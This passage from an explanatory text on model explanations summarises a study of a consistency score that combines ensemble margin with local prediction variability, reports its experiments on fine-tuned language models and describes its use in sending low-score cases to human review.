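When a full report is too expensive, a cheaper check can at least show which cases deserve one. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, developed such a check for predictions. For an ensemble of $M$ classifiers with average probability $\bar f(x)$, they compute

$$c(x) = \Big|\bar f(x) - \tfrac12\Big| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\big|f_m(x) - f_m(v_j)\big|,$$

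where $v_1,\dots,v_S$ are random points at a small fixed distance from $x$. The first term is the ensemble margin, the distance of the average probability from the decision threshold. The second is the average change in the members' predictions when the input moves slightly. An average probability of 0.90 with a typical change of 0.05 gives a score of 0.35. An average of 0.55 with the same change gives 0.

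The team fine-tuned language models on two text datasets and two tabular ones. For each combination of model and dataset, they kept 100 versions whose error was within three percentage points of the best. They compared scores from small ensembles with the disagreement among all 100 versions. The combined score tracked this disagreement better than the margin or the local variability alone. Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble from one model to five.

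Banerjee and colleagues send cases with low consistency scores to a human reviewer. In a test on detecting paraphrases, about 40% of errors escaped review with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Some errors still escape partly because the scores measure consistency, and models can agree and all be wrong.

A low score also suggests that the explanation is unstable. If another acceptable model would have approved the applicant, the reasons for the refusal depend on which model the bank happened to train. A high score is much weaker evidence that the explanation is stable. The hospital's split population, for example, could have a large and locally stable margin even though the models rely on different tests. Detecting that difference requires comparing the attributions themselves, which with five models means computing five explanations per patient.
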